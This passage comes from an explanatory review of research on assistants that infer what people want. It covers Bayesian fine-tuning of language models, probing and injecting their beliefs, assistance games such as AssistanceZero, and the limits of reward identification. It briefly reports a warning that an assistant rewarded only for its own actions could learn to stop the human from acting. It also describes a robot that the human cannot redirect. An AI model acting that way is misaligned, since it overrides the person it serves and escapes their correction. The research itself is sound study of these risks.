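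Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. They rated how much they cared about each feature and then chose flights, but their choices matched their ratings only about 60% of the time. The untuned models were more accurate with these people than with simulated users, at around 60% for Gemma, but they did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights, which a model can guess without learning about the individual. The tuned models and the Bayesian Assistant were less accurate with real people than with simulated users, and the Bayes-tuned models did better than the Assistant. The Bayes-tuned Gemma was also more accurate than the Assistant with simulated users who chose the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time.

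The team describes this as an advantage of language models over symbolic ones, but they compared the language model with a Bayesian Assistant that assumes people never make mistakes. If the user makes a single mistake, that Assistant permanently rules out the user's true preferences. A Boltzmann human model would have still given those preferences some probability, so the result doesn't show that the language model is more robust than Bayesian inference in general.

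### Asking the models what they believe

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models directly about the user's preferences, such as how strongly the user preferred cheap flights on a scale of 1 to 5. They fed the answers into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule and compared the resulting recommendations with the models' own.

For the Bayes-tuned Gemma, recommendations based on its stated beliefs were right 72% of the time, close to the 76% for its direct recommendations. For the Bayes-tuned Qwen, the figures were 36% and 68%. Tuning had almost doubled the accuracy of Qwen's direct recommendations without improving its description of the user. Either Qwen had an estimate of the user's preferences that it could not state, or it chose flights without one.

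In another experiment, learning to infer a reward did not automatically teach Gemma to act on it. The team trained the model only to state the Bayesian Assistant's most probable reward function, not to recommend flights. Recommendations based on its stated beliefs would have been 79% accurate, but the ones it actually made were only 55% accurate.

### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision-maker

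*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looks inside these same models. It sets four increasingly demanding requirements. The table gives a main result for each, for the Gemma models.

| Requirement | Measure | Bayes-tuned | Oracle-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act like a Bayesian | Share of recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
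| Represent the belief | Distance of the decoded belief from the Assistant's (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Use the belief | Balanced accuracy after injecting a new belief (0.5 means no effect) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turn the belief into the right choice | Gain from applying an explicit decision rule to the decoded belief | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The Bayes-tuned model's mistakes were also more sensible than the oracle-tuned model's. When the Bayes-tuned model disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The oracle-tuned model's averages were 48% and 26%. Both models disagreed with the Assistant more often when the flights were close in expected reward.

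Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either model's agreement with the Assistant. This is a weaker check than the invariance tests that small bandit-playing transformers failed, because individual recommendations could change with the order while the average agreement stayed the same.

### Reading the belief from the hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token at each layer by a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. To find out whether these hidden states contain a belief about the user, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant would assign to the five possible values of each preference. A linear probe makes its predictions from weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state.

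The team measured the probes' error with the KL divergence. For the belief after four rounds, the error at the best layer was 0.25 in the Bayes-tuned model and 0.40 in the oracle-tuned model. A probe that always gave the five values equal probability would score between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the feature. The belief became readable at around layers 15 to 25 of Gemma's 42. In the untuned model, the probes recovered almost no information about the belief.

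Both kinds of tuning trained Gemma only to name flights, without labels for the user's preferences. Its hidden states still came to contain an approximate posterior over the reward, which the optimality theorem does not guarantee.

A belief that can be decoded from a model may still not affect its recommendation. The team found a hint of this in its data, where more accurate decoded beliefs did not predict choices closer to the Assistant's.

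### Replacing the belief

To test whether the models use the belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed it in the middle of a dialogue:

1. Take the 500 training examples in which the Bayesian Assistant believes most strongly that the user likes, say, long flights. Average the model's hidden states over these examples to get a prototype of that belief.
2. In a new dialogue, replace the model's hidden states with an equal blend of the original and the prototype. Do this across eight layers, starting at the user's fourth reply and continuing for the next 32 tokens.
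3. Give the Bayesian Assistant the same new belief and work out which flight it would now recommend.
4. Check whether the model changes its recommendation in the same cases and to the same flight.

The Assistant changed its recommendation in only about a third of cases, so a model that ignored the injection would seem to do well on plain accuracy. To correct for this, the team averaged the accuracy on cases where the recommendation should change with the accuracy on cases where it should stay the same. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5 on this balanced measure.

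The Bayes-tuned Gemma scored 0.77, and replacing the prototype with a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that its recommendations depend on an estimate of what the user wants. The oracle-tuned Gemma scored 0.52, but the team chose the layers and the number of tokens to suit the Bayes-tuned model, so other settings might have affected the oracle-tuned one more.

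The injection's effect also varied between model families. It was smaller in the Bayes-tuned Llama and almost absent in the Bayes-tuned Qwen, which is consistent with Qwen's poor answers when Qiu and colleagues asked it about the user. Qwen's recommendations are much better than chance, but neither test has found a belief that controls them.

Injection shows that a belief affects the choice, but not how the model formed it. An exact Bayesian can update a running posterior after every round or go back over all the rounds at once when it needs to choose, and it gets the same answer either way. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some connections between tokens so that information could flow in only one of these two ways. Agreement with the Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when Gemma could only combine all the rounds at once, and to 0.56 when it could only pass a summary from round to round. Gemma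 seems to rely more on combining all the rounds at once than on keeping a running posterior, though neither method fully describes what it does.

### From belief to choice

The oracle-tuned model could score lower than the Bayes-tuned model because its beliefs are worse or because it uses them poorly. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by swapping prototypes between the models. Injecting the Bayes-tuned model's prototypes into the oracle-tuned model raised its balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the Bayes-tuned model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore help the oracle-tuned model, but they do not raise it to the Bayes-tuned model's level. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the models encode beliefs differently, so neither can fully use the other's prototypes.

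A second test avoids that problem. The team applied the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule to each model's decoded beliefs, bypassing the model's own choice. For the Bayes-tuned Gemma, agreement with the Assistant rose by only 0.02, to 0.86, so its choices were already about as good as its decoded beliefs allowed. For the oracle-tuned Gemma, agreement rose by 0.09, to 0.78, which is more than half of the original gap between the two models. Much of the oracle-tuned model's weakness therefore lies in acting on information it already has.

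Llama showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.03 and 0.10. In Qwen, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.07 for the Bayes-tuned model and 0.06 for the oracle-tuned one.

### Why the correct answers taught less

The Bayes-tuned models show that a language model can learn to copy an explicit Bayesian model and acquire some of its internal structure. But someone first had to write that Bayesian model, with a complete list of possible users and a correct human model. Ordinary meta-training has no Bayesian model to copy. Oracle tuning is closer to ordinary meta-training because it draws a user, hides θ and trains the network with log loss to predict that user's choices.

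The log-loss argument implies that the ideal oracle-tuned network would give each flight its exact posterior predictive probability, so its top recommendation would be the flight the user is most likely to choose. The Bayesian Assistant's rule is very close but not identical, because the Assistant maximises expected reward. Suppose 40% of the remaining users would choose flight A, 35% flight B and 25% flight C, and B is a close second for everyone who doesn't choose it. The Assistant could recommend B, even though A is the most likely choice. On dialogues like those in training, the ideal oracle-tuned network would therefore be at least as accurate as the Assistant, so the objective does not explain why oracle tuning did worse.

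One likely reason is that the oracle's answers are noisy training targets. After one round, the Bayesian Assistant is right 58% of the time, so the oracle's next answer differs from the best available guess in about 42% of cases, and nothing in the dialogue explains why. A network trained on the oracle's answers has to average over many similar dialogues to find the best guess, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation gives that guess directly, except when flights tie.

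A control experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained Gemma on an oracle that recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time. If a user has probability p of choosing a flight, this noisy oracle recommends it with probability

0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

The most likely flight is still the one recommended most often, so an ideal network would make the same top choice as before. In practice, accuracy fell from 61% to 45%. The training run was evidently far from its theoretical optimum, and noise in the targets made the result worse.

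More data would normally average out such noise. Mikulik and colleagues trained their networks for far longer on problems as simple as a biased coin, while Gemma's training was a single pass through 6,240 dialogues. But Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from more examples. They do not give the number of examples or separate results for each teacher, so this counts against the explanation but does not rule it out.

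The training dialogues also differ from the test in a way that theory predicts should matter. The oracle always recommends the user's own choice, so the user always replies that the recommendation was correct, and the oracle-tuned model never sees a user correct the assistant. In the test, the model starts with no information about the user, so its first recommendation is often wrong and the user corrects it. Log loss does not constrain what a network does after a kind of history that never occurred in training.

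The model might, for example, have learned to treat the assistant's recommendation as the user's preference, since the two always agreed in training. After a wrong guess, it would infer the wrong preferences from its own recommendation, as in the self-delusion problem. The user's correction, which names the preferred flight, should limit this error, but only if the model has learned to use that part of the reply. The Bayesian Assistant is wrong in roughly 40% of rounds, so the Bayes-tuned model's training data included many corrections.

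The noisy oracle's dialogues also contain corrections, but the model trained on them still did poorly. Corrections alone are therefore not enough, but this result doesn't show whether the lack of them hurt the ordinary oracle-tuned model, because the control also made the targets noisier. A cleaner experiment, which neither paper includes, would put wrong recommendations and corrections into the earlier rounds while still training the model only on the user's true choices. This would amount to the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed as a remedy for self-delusion.

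The flight results therefore show that a short fine-tuning run on correct answers produced a weaker version of Bayesian reward inference, in which the model formed a partly accurate belief but made little use of it. They do not show that ordinary meta-training fails to produce Bayesian reward inference.

### Students that also choose what to ask

In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, users reveal their choices regardless of what the assistant does. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a language model to ask questions as well as infer preferences. In their film task, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight attributes of a film. The assistant can ask ten questions about which of two films the user would prefer, and must then recommend one of 40 other films.

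Their teacher is a small program that keeps an approximate Bayesian belief about the weights, with a bell curve for each one. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. If the answers are reliable, a question whose two answers are equally likely under the current belief provides one bit on average, while one with a 90/10 split provides 0.47 bits.

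This rule is simpler than Bayes-optimal questioning. An assistant that follows it plans only one question ahead and seeks information about the weights even when no answer could change the recommendation. In the kitchen example, it could keep asking questions after two coffee choices, when fetching coffee is already the better action.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the teacher's dialogues in two ways. One student model learned only to reproduce the teacher's questions and final recommendation. The other also learned to output the teacher's estimate of the eight weights at each turn and, before recommending a film, a score for each of the 40 candidates.

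| Assistant | Recommended the user's best film |
|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 3.2% |
| Student trained on actions only | 8.5% |
| Student that also writes its belief | 34.5% |
| Teacher | 41.0% |

The researchers then found that the actions-only student had gathered useful evidence but could not turn it into a good recommendation. Given the teacher's questions and answers, the student still found the best film only 8.5% of the time. A near-exact Bayesian calculation applied to the student's own questions and answers found it 30.5% of the time.

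Copying recommendations was enough for the Bayes-tuned flight models, but that task has only four features and three options. Choosing among 40 films requires the model to estimate eight weights and compare 40 sums, which is a lot to compute without writing anything down. Writing down its belief also makes the student easier to check. In 97.6% of dialogues, it recommended the film with the highest written score, and its final written weights were close to those of a near-exact posterior based on the same answers.

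Question quality remained a weakness. The student that wrote out its belief repeated a question on 30% of its turns, compared with 6% for the teacher. A more accurate teacher, which represented its belief with 200,000 weighted samples, found the best film 56.2% of the time, and its student did so 40.9% of the time.

A word-guessing task from the same paper gives some indirect support to the idea that missing corrections matter. In this task, the student lists the words that are still possible. In a few games, it wrongly crossed out the secret word, then usually repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts. Across 15 such games played by two students, the secret word returned to the list only once. The teacher never makes this mistake, so its dialogues contain no examples of recovering from it.

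Other researchers are training models on written beliefs in settings where the exact answer is harder to compute. *BALAR* (2026) trains a student to copy a Bayesian agent's belief and next question in dialogues with patients. It then trains the student further on pairs of questions to prefer the one with the highest information gain over the one with the lowest. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) does something similar for a negotiating partner's priorities, which can be ordered in six ways. Its teacher uses another language model to score how well each order fits the dialogue, so the posterior the student learns is only as good as those scores.

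### Whether the skill carries over

van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, take the hotel and shopping results to suggest that language models can absorb the core principles of Bayesian inference. The experiments of Li and colleagues point to a narrower skill. They trained students on two of their three tasks (films, word guessing and identifying hidden electronic circuits) and tested them on the third. The student that had not trained on films found the best one 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the untuned model under the same instructions. On circuits, the student asked less informative questions than the untuned model did.

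The two sets of results are compatible. In the flight, hotel and shopping tasks, the model picks one of three options and learns from the user's reply, while the film, word and circuit tasks differ in what is hidden, what the model can ask and what it must finally produce. Li and colleagues also used only one small model and one training run per condition, so training on a wider range of tasks might still produce a more general skill.

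## Assistants trained in games where the human's goal is hidden

The language models that recommended flights learned by copying a teacher's answers. In an assistance game, designers can instead score the assistant only on the outcome it shares with the human. From that score, the network has to learn both to infer what the person wants and to act on it. In theory, the best network would behave like a Bayesian planner, but training often stops well short of that.

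### Reading a partner's goal in small gridworlds

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant alongside a second network, the principal, which stands in for the human. The two networks share a 5 × 5 grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Both gain a point when either collects an object of the target kind and lose a point when either collects one of the other kind. Only the principal's input shows which kind is the target. The networks learn from the rewards only after each ten-step episode ends, and they cannot exchange messages, so the assistant has to infer the target from the principal's movements.

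After training, the pairs averaged 4.6 points on new layouts. A principal working alone scored 4.0, and a pair whose assistant could see the target scored 4.9, so the trained assistant provided two-thirds of the benefit of one that knew the goal. An assistant without memory moved around but never collected anything.

In *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points when the principal lost 0.4 points for each move. The assistant could learn the principal's goal even when the principal stood still. In a one-dimensional game where objects appear one at a time, the principal collects the first object if it is the right kind and otherwise doesn't move. Either way, the assistant then collects the right kind for the rest of the episode. A Bayesian would also infer the goal from the principal staying still, because a principal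 with the other goal would have moved. The pair did not find the best strategy, in which the principal takes one step towards a good object and leaves the assistant to collect it.

Training also produced behavior that worked as a question. In one version of the game, the assistant could see the target in half of the episodes, and the principal was not told which ones. When the assistant could not see the target, it moved into the principal's view, and the principal stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting.

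These signals are conventions that each pair developed during training, so a human partner may not share them. Ten people replaced the principal in a version where the assistant saw images of the grid. They scored 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the trained pairs scored 4.6. In 12% of games, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. In the other games, people did as well as the trained principals, so the shortfall came from errors in inferring the goal rather than from poor coordination afterwards. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different principals.

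### Predicting the person before helping

*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) separated the two parts of the problem more clearly. Its helper watches the first four steps of four episodes by the same agent, then sees that agent in a new layout and decides whether to open a shortcut in a wall. Opening it carries a small penalty, so the helper has to infer which of four goals the agent is heading for.

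A helper trained only on the outcome learned to summarise each agent in two numbers, and agents with the same goal got similar pairs of numbers, although nobody had labelled the goals. Its average score was −4.66, about halfway between the −4.82 of a helper that never watched the agent and the −4.48 of one that knew the goal. Helpers that first learned to predict the agents' actions or goals reached −4.59, and their results varied less between training runs.

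A similar difference appears when the hidden quantity is a partner's strategy. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players carry coloured coins to matching banks, and the partner collects one colour, the other, or alternates. A recurrent network trained on reward alone scored 7.7, while the paper's own method, MeLIBA, scored 10.1. MeLIBA trains one network to predict the partner's future actions and passes that network's belief, including its uncertainty, to a separate policy. Both methods found the Bayes-optimal strategy in a much smaller game, so the advantage of predicting the partner appeared only in the harder one.

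A simple classifier could partly recover the partner's type from the reward-trained network's memory. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the network had not learned to use this information. It still did far better than a policy that couldn't adapt, which scored 1.3.

### A building game with 10^400 possible goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10^400, in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. The goal is to build a house whose design only the human can see. Both players can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. They both gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each incorrect one. The test houses do not appear in training.

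In their first experiments, a fixed network that imitates recorded players stands in for the human. They first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that gradually makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. They then developed a new method, AssistanceZero.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
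|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to a noisy training signal. For example, placing a block that has a 60% chance of being right earns the assistant 0.2 points on average but loses a point 40% of the time. The human's actions also affect the shared score, which adds noise. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building. Once it has stopped, it gets little evidence about when building would help.

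The best PPO variant had no memory, received reward only for its own actions, and got an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. Rewarding only its own actions changes the game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give the assistant an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### How AssistanceZero separates prediction from action

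AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search tries out sequences of moves and estimates where they lead. In chess, the program is given the rules and what counts as winning, but an assistant has to predict what the human will do next and which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, called heads: promising actions for the assistant, the expected future reward, the human's next action, and the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.

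To choose an action, the program repeats these steps, 100 times during training:

1. Pick an assistant action that looks valuable or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Sample a human action from the network's prediction and work out the resulting state of the building.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new position, use the network to estimate the reward from there on, and update the estimates for the actions that led to it.

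If the goal head gives a 70% chance that a location should contain stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network also predicts the goal again at each simulated position, so the search can account for what the human's next action might reveal.

Training moves the action head towards the search's choices. The goal head learns with log loss from the true design, which the simulator provides, so an ideal goal head would give the exact posterior probability of each block type at each location. This would still be less than a full posterior over houses. If a wall is equally likely to be three or four blocks high, the head can assign 50% probability to every block in the fourth row, but it does not represent that these blocks are either all present or all absent.

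Laidlaw and colleagues found that adding a goal-prediction loss to the best PPO variant reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%, so predicting the goal was not enough on its own. AssistanceZero didn't need its search after training, since it built 27.3% of the house with the search turned off. During training, the search probably helped by using the goal predictions to produce better actions for the network to learn from. AssistanceZero also reuses data from old episodes, which PPO doesn't, and no experiment isolates the effect of each difference.

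Memory was essential. Without it, AssistanceZero built essentially nothing, even though the current state shows which player last changed each block.

### The distance from the optimum

Both methods used the same decision problem and simulated human, so the same Bayesian policy was optimal for both, but neither was guaranteed to reach it. Reward training came very close to the exact solution for Mikulik and colleagues' 20-step, two-armed bandits. In the Minecraft game, the assistant has over 20,000 actions, many of them unavailable at any moment, and an episode can last 1,500 steps. Nobody has computed the optimal policy for this game, so it is unclear how far 27% is from the best possible result.

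Finding a good strategy is harder still if the human has to learn one too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many short rounds. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both receive the reward. Even with only ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies.

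They give efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This worst-case limit comes from having to choose the human's signals and the assistant's responses together. If the human's strategy is fixed and known, the assistant's best response in this one-step game is easy to compute.

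### Which simulated human to train with

An assistant trained with a fixed simulated human learns to help that human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise reward, one using PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, which approximates the Boltzmann model. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 episodes, half of them with a human assistant. The other three used piKL, a tree search that favours actions to which an imitation model assigns high probability. The table compares the main types with real players building alone. Prediction error is the average log loss, so lower is better.

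| Human model | Error in predicting real players | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built too quickly and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation models predicted them better, but small errors accumulated and their building slowed down. piKL came close to real players on both measures. When the team tested each assistant with all eight human models, the piKL-trained assistants did best overall and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst.

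When piKL played the human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained similarly to a chatbot, first on simulated building and then on recordings of an expert human assistant, built 2.9%.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. These results show that AssistanceZero can also help real people, but not how closely its goal predictions match a Bayesian posterior.

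### Learning from a correction

The participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one example, it built walls that were too tall. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others. This looks like belief updating, because people rarely break correct blocks. A broken block is therefore evidence that the human wants a lower wall, in which case the rest of the row is wrong too.

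A much simpler rule would produce the same behaviour: when the human breaks a block that the assistant placed, the assistant breaks its other blocks in that row. The network's input shows who last changed each block, so it contains the information this rule requires.

The two explanations predict different behavior when earlier evidence conflicts with a correction. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to break a block in the top row if the wall should be lower. If both heights were equally likely beforehand, one broken block raises the probability of the lower wall to 91%. But if the person had already built the opposite wall to full height, making the taller design 20 times as likely, the taller design would still be twice as likely after the same correction. A Bayesian assistant would then leave the other blocks alone, while an assistant following the simple rule would break them. Laidlaw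 and colleagues do not report a test of this kind.

The goal head offers another way to check. When the search is on, it estimates rewards using the goal head's predictions, so those predictions affect the assistant's choices by design. When the search is off, the action head chooses directly from the network's shared internal state, without using the goal head's output. The assistant performs equally well in this mode, so its success doesn't show whether it still relies on an estimate of the goal. Researchers could test this by changing the internal representation of the goal, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with the flight-recommendation models.

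In general, helpfulness is also weak evidence of reward inference, because some actions are useful for many goals. Digging a foundation, for example, helps with almost any house. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this idea to train a coding assistant without inferring the human's goal. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the human.

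### Assistants that list possible goals

Designers can make an assistant's inferences easier to check by having it write them down. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train language models to watch someone and list several possible goals m_i with probabilities q_i. A separate planner then uses the list to decide how to help. The training reward does not require anyone to know the person's true goal:

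Σ_i q_i log[P(actions | m_i) P(m_i)] − Σ_i q_i log q_i

For a given list, this is highest when each q_i is proportional to P(actions | m_i) P(m_i), which is Bayes' rule applied to the listed goals. In the household experiments, another language model estimates both terms, so the resulting probabilities depend on its predictions of how people behave.

In simulated household tasks, a small model trained this way helped the simulated person finish 19.1% faster, compared with 2.3% before training. Limiting it to one goal at a time reduced the speedup to 10.3%, and removing the second sum, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals, reduced it to 5.2%. Keeping track of uncertainty therefore made the assistant more useful. Twelve people who used the trained assistant finished 19.7% faster than when working alone.

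### When each player considers how the other reasons

Most of these assistants treat a person's actions as attempts to complete the task, but people also act to communicate, for example by placing a block where it will make the design obvious. Such behaviour is called pedagogic, and an assistant that allows for it when interpreting actions is called pragmatic. Woodward and colleagues' pairs of networks developed such signals because both networks were learning. Laidlaw and colleagues' piKL model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so its search never chooses an action to inform the assistant. Its imitation component, however, may have learned some signalling from the recorded players.

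*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works out the difference with an explicit posterior. In its example, a partly built structure needs two more blocks, one from the human and one from the robot. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

A literal robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wants A always places a block at the side, while someone who wants B does so half the time, so a side placement doubles the odds of A. If b is the prior probability of A, the posterior is

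P(A | side) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human places a block on top, the robot becomes certain of B, so a human who wants A has no way to get it. This happens whenever b is below one-third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term because the human can't redirect it.

If the human anticipates how the literal robot will respond, including its occasional mistakes, someone who wants B does slightly better by placing a block on top, because this removes any doubt about the goal, while someone who wants A still does better with the side. A pragmatic robot that expects this reasoning can therefore treat the side as a signal for A and the top as one for B. If people choose reliably enough, the robot's posterior approaches certainty after one action, whatever the prior was.

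Signalling doesn't reduce the reward here because someone who wants B can place the blocks in either order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies.

The benefit depends on whether the person actually signals. With a prior of 0.2 for A, the robot completes the right shape this often:

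| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot misreads half of those who want B if people do not signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are still easier to control, even when their assumptions about people are wrong, because the robots respond more to what people do. In this example, a person who learns the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but nobody can get A from the literal one.

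With an explicit posterior, designers can find this problem before anyone uses the robot, because the formula shows which priors prevent a correction from working. They can then change the prior or the human model without retraining anything. With a trained policy like AssistanceZero's, they would have to discover such cases by testing. However, the explicit method's running time grows in proportion to the number of possible goals, so it is practical for two shapes but not for 10^400 houses.

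## How an exact Bayesian inferrer can still infer the wrong reward

An assistant that computed its posterior perfectly could still be wrong about what a person wants. Bayes' rule combines the person's behaviour with a prior and a model of human behaviour, both of which someone has to supply. The person's behaviour may fit several rewards equally well, the model may misdescribe people, or the prior may leave out the true reward. Training the network for longer doesn't fix any of these problems.

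### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything a person does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational person, they found two changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged.

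One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′. Φ gives each situation a number, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Entering the kitchen then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which is 9 when discounted to the moment of entering. The two cancel, so the person's plans stay the same.

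The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. If a drinks machine dispenses coffee or tea with equal probability, someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 will use it as often as someone with the opposite values. This ambiguity is harmless while the assistant only has to decide whether to press the button. Once an engineer sets the machine to dispense only coffee, pressing the button is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second.

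Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action has different effects in a new environment, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can assign that action any value. The proof relies on rewards that depend on both an action and its outcome. They suggest using data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. In the kitchen example, a few direct choices between coffee and tea would be enough.

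If two rewards predict the same behaviour, seeing that behaviour does not change their relative probabilities from the prior. An exact Bayesian assistant therefore stays uncertain between them instead of becoming overconfident, and it can ask. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if an action is optimal under two goals, seeing it once cannot make an assistant certain of either, even if the person never makes mistakes.

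Mistakes can reveal how strong a preference is. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person who values coffee one unit more than tea chooses coffee 73% of the time, and one who values it two units more chooses it 88% of the time. If neither made mistakes, both would choose coffee every time, and their choices would not show whose preference was stronger. But the assistant can infer the strength of a preference from mistakes only if it knows how people make them.

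### Separating preferences from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows neither a person's reward nor their planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. Suppose the observer sees someone always take coffee over tea. The person might prefer coffee and choose well, prefer tea and always choose badly, or have no preference and take coffee regardless. For every possible reward, some planner produces exactly this behaviour. Observing the person in more situations does not narrow down the reward, because a planner can be chosen to match the behaviour there too.

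Favouring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain roughly as much information as the behaviour itself. "This person wants nothing and just acts this way" needs hardly any more, so it is among the simplest. A realistic explanation must also describe the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes the price they will pay for chocolate.

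Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the program's length. An explanation in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want, and always fails to get it, is therefore about as simple as the true one. But even a small difference in length can matter a lot, because under a prior that halves with every extra bit, ten more bits make an explanation about 1,000 times less likely. The explanation without any preferences is a greater threat, because the realistic one could be far longer. They argue for this difference in length informally and call it a conjecture.

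They hope that modest assumptions about people will be enough. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some such assumptions. The kitchen example, where 30% of people prefer coffee, shows that a weak assumption may be enough. Suppose the assistant does not know how often people choose their preferred drink and considers every figure from 0% to 100% equally likely. The probability that someone prefers coffee then stays at 0.3 however often they choose it, because the choices fit a tea lover who usually chooses the other drink as well as they fit a coffee lover who usually chooses coffee. If the assistant assumes only that the figure is above 50%, two coffee choices raise the probability to 0.75 and five raise it to 0.96.

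Choices alone cannot confirm that assumption. Someone who drinks coffee every day while trying to quit may violate it. Better predictions do not confirm the assumption either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences and decision errors together, using language models with assigned personas as subjects. The joint model generally predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal behaviour under the assigned preferences, but a different split between preferences and errors could predict the same choices.

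In meta-training, the designers choose a model of how people's preferences lead to their behavior, and the simulated people follow it. This model gives the network the assumptions it needs to separate preferences from irrationality. If the model is wrong, the network can infer the wrong reward even when its Bayesian inference is exact under that model.

### When the human model is wrong

If the simulated people choose their preferred drink 80% of the time but real people do so only 60% of the time, a perfectly trained network outputs a 0.873 probability that the person prefers coffee after two coffee choices. The correct probability is 0.491. The network therefore fetches coffee, which gives an average reward of 0.491, when asking would have given 0.8. With the correct human model, asking would remain better until coffee led tea by six choices.

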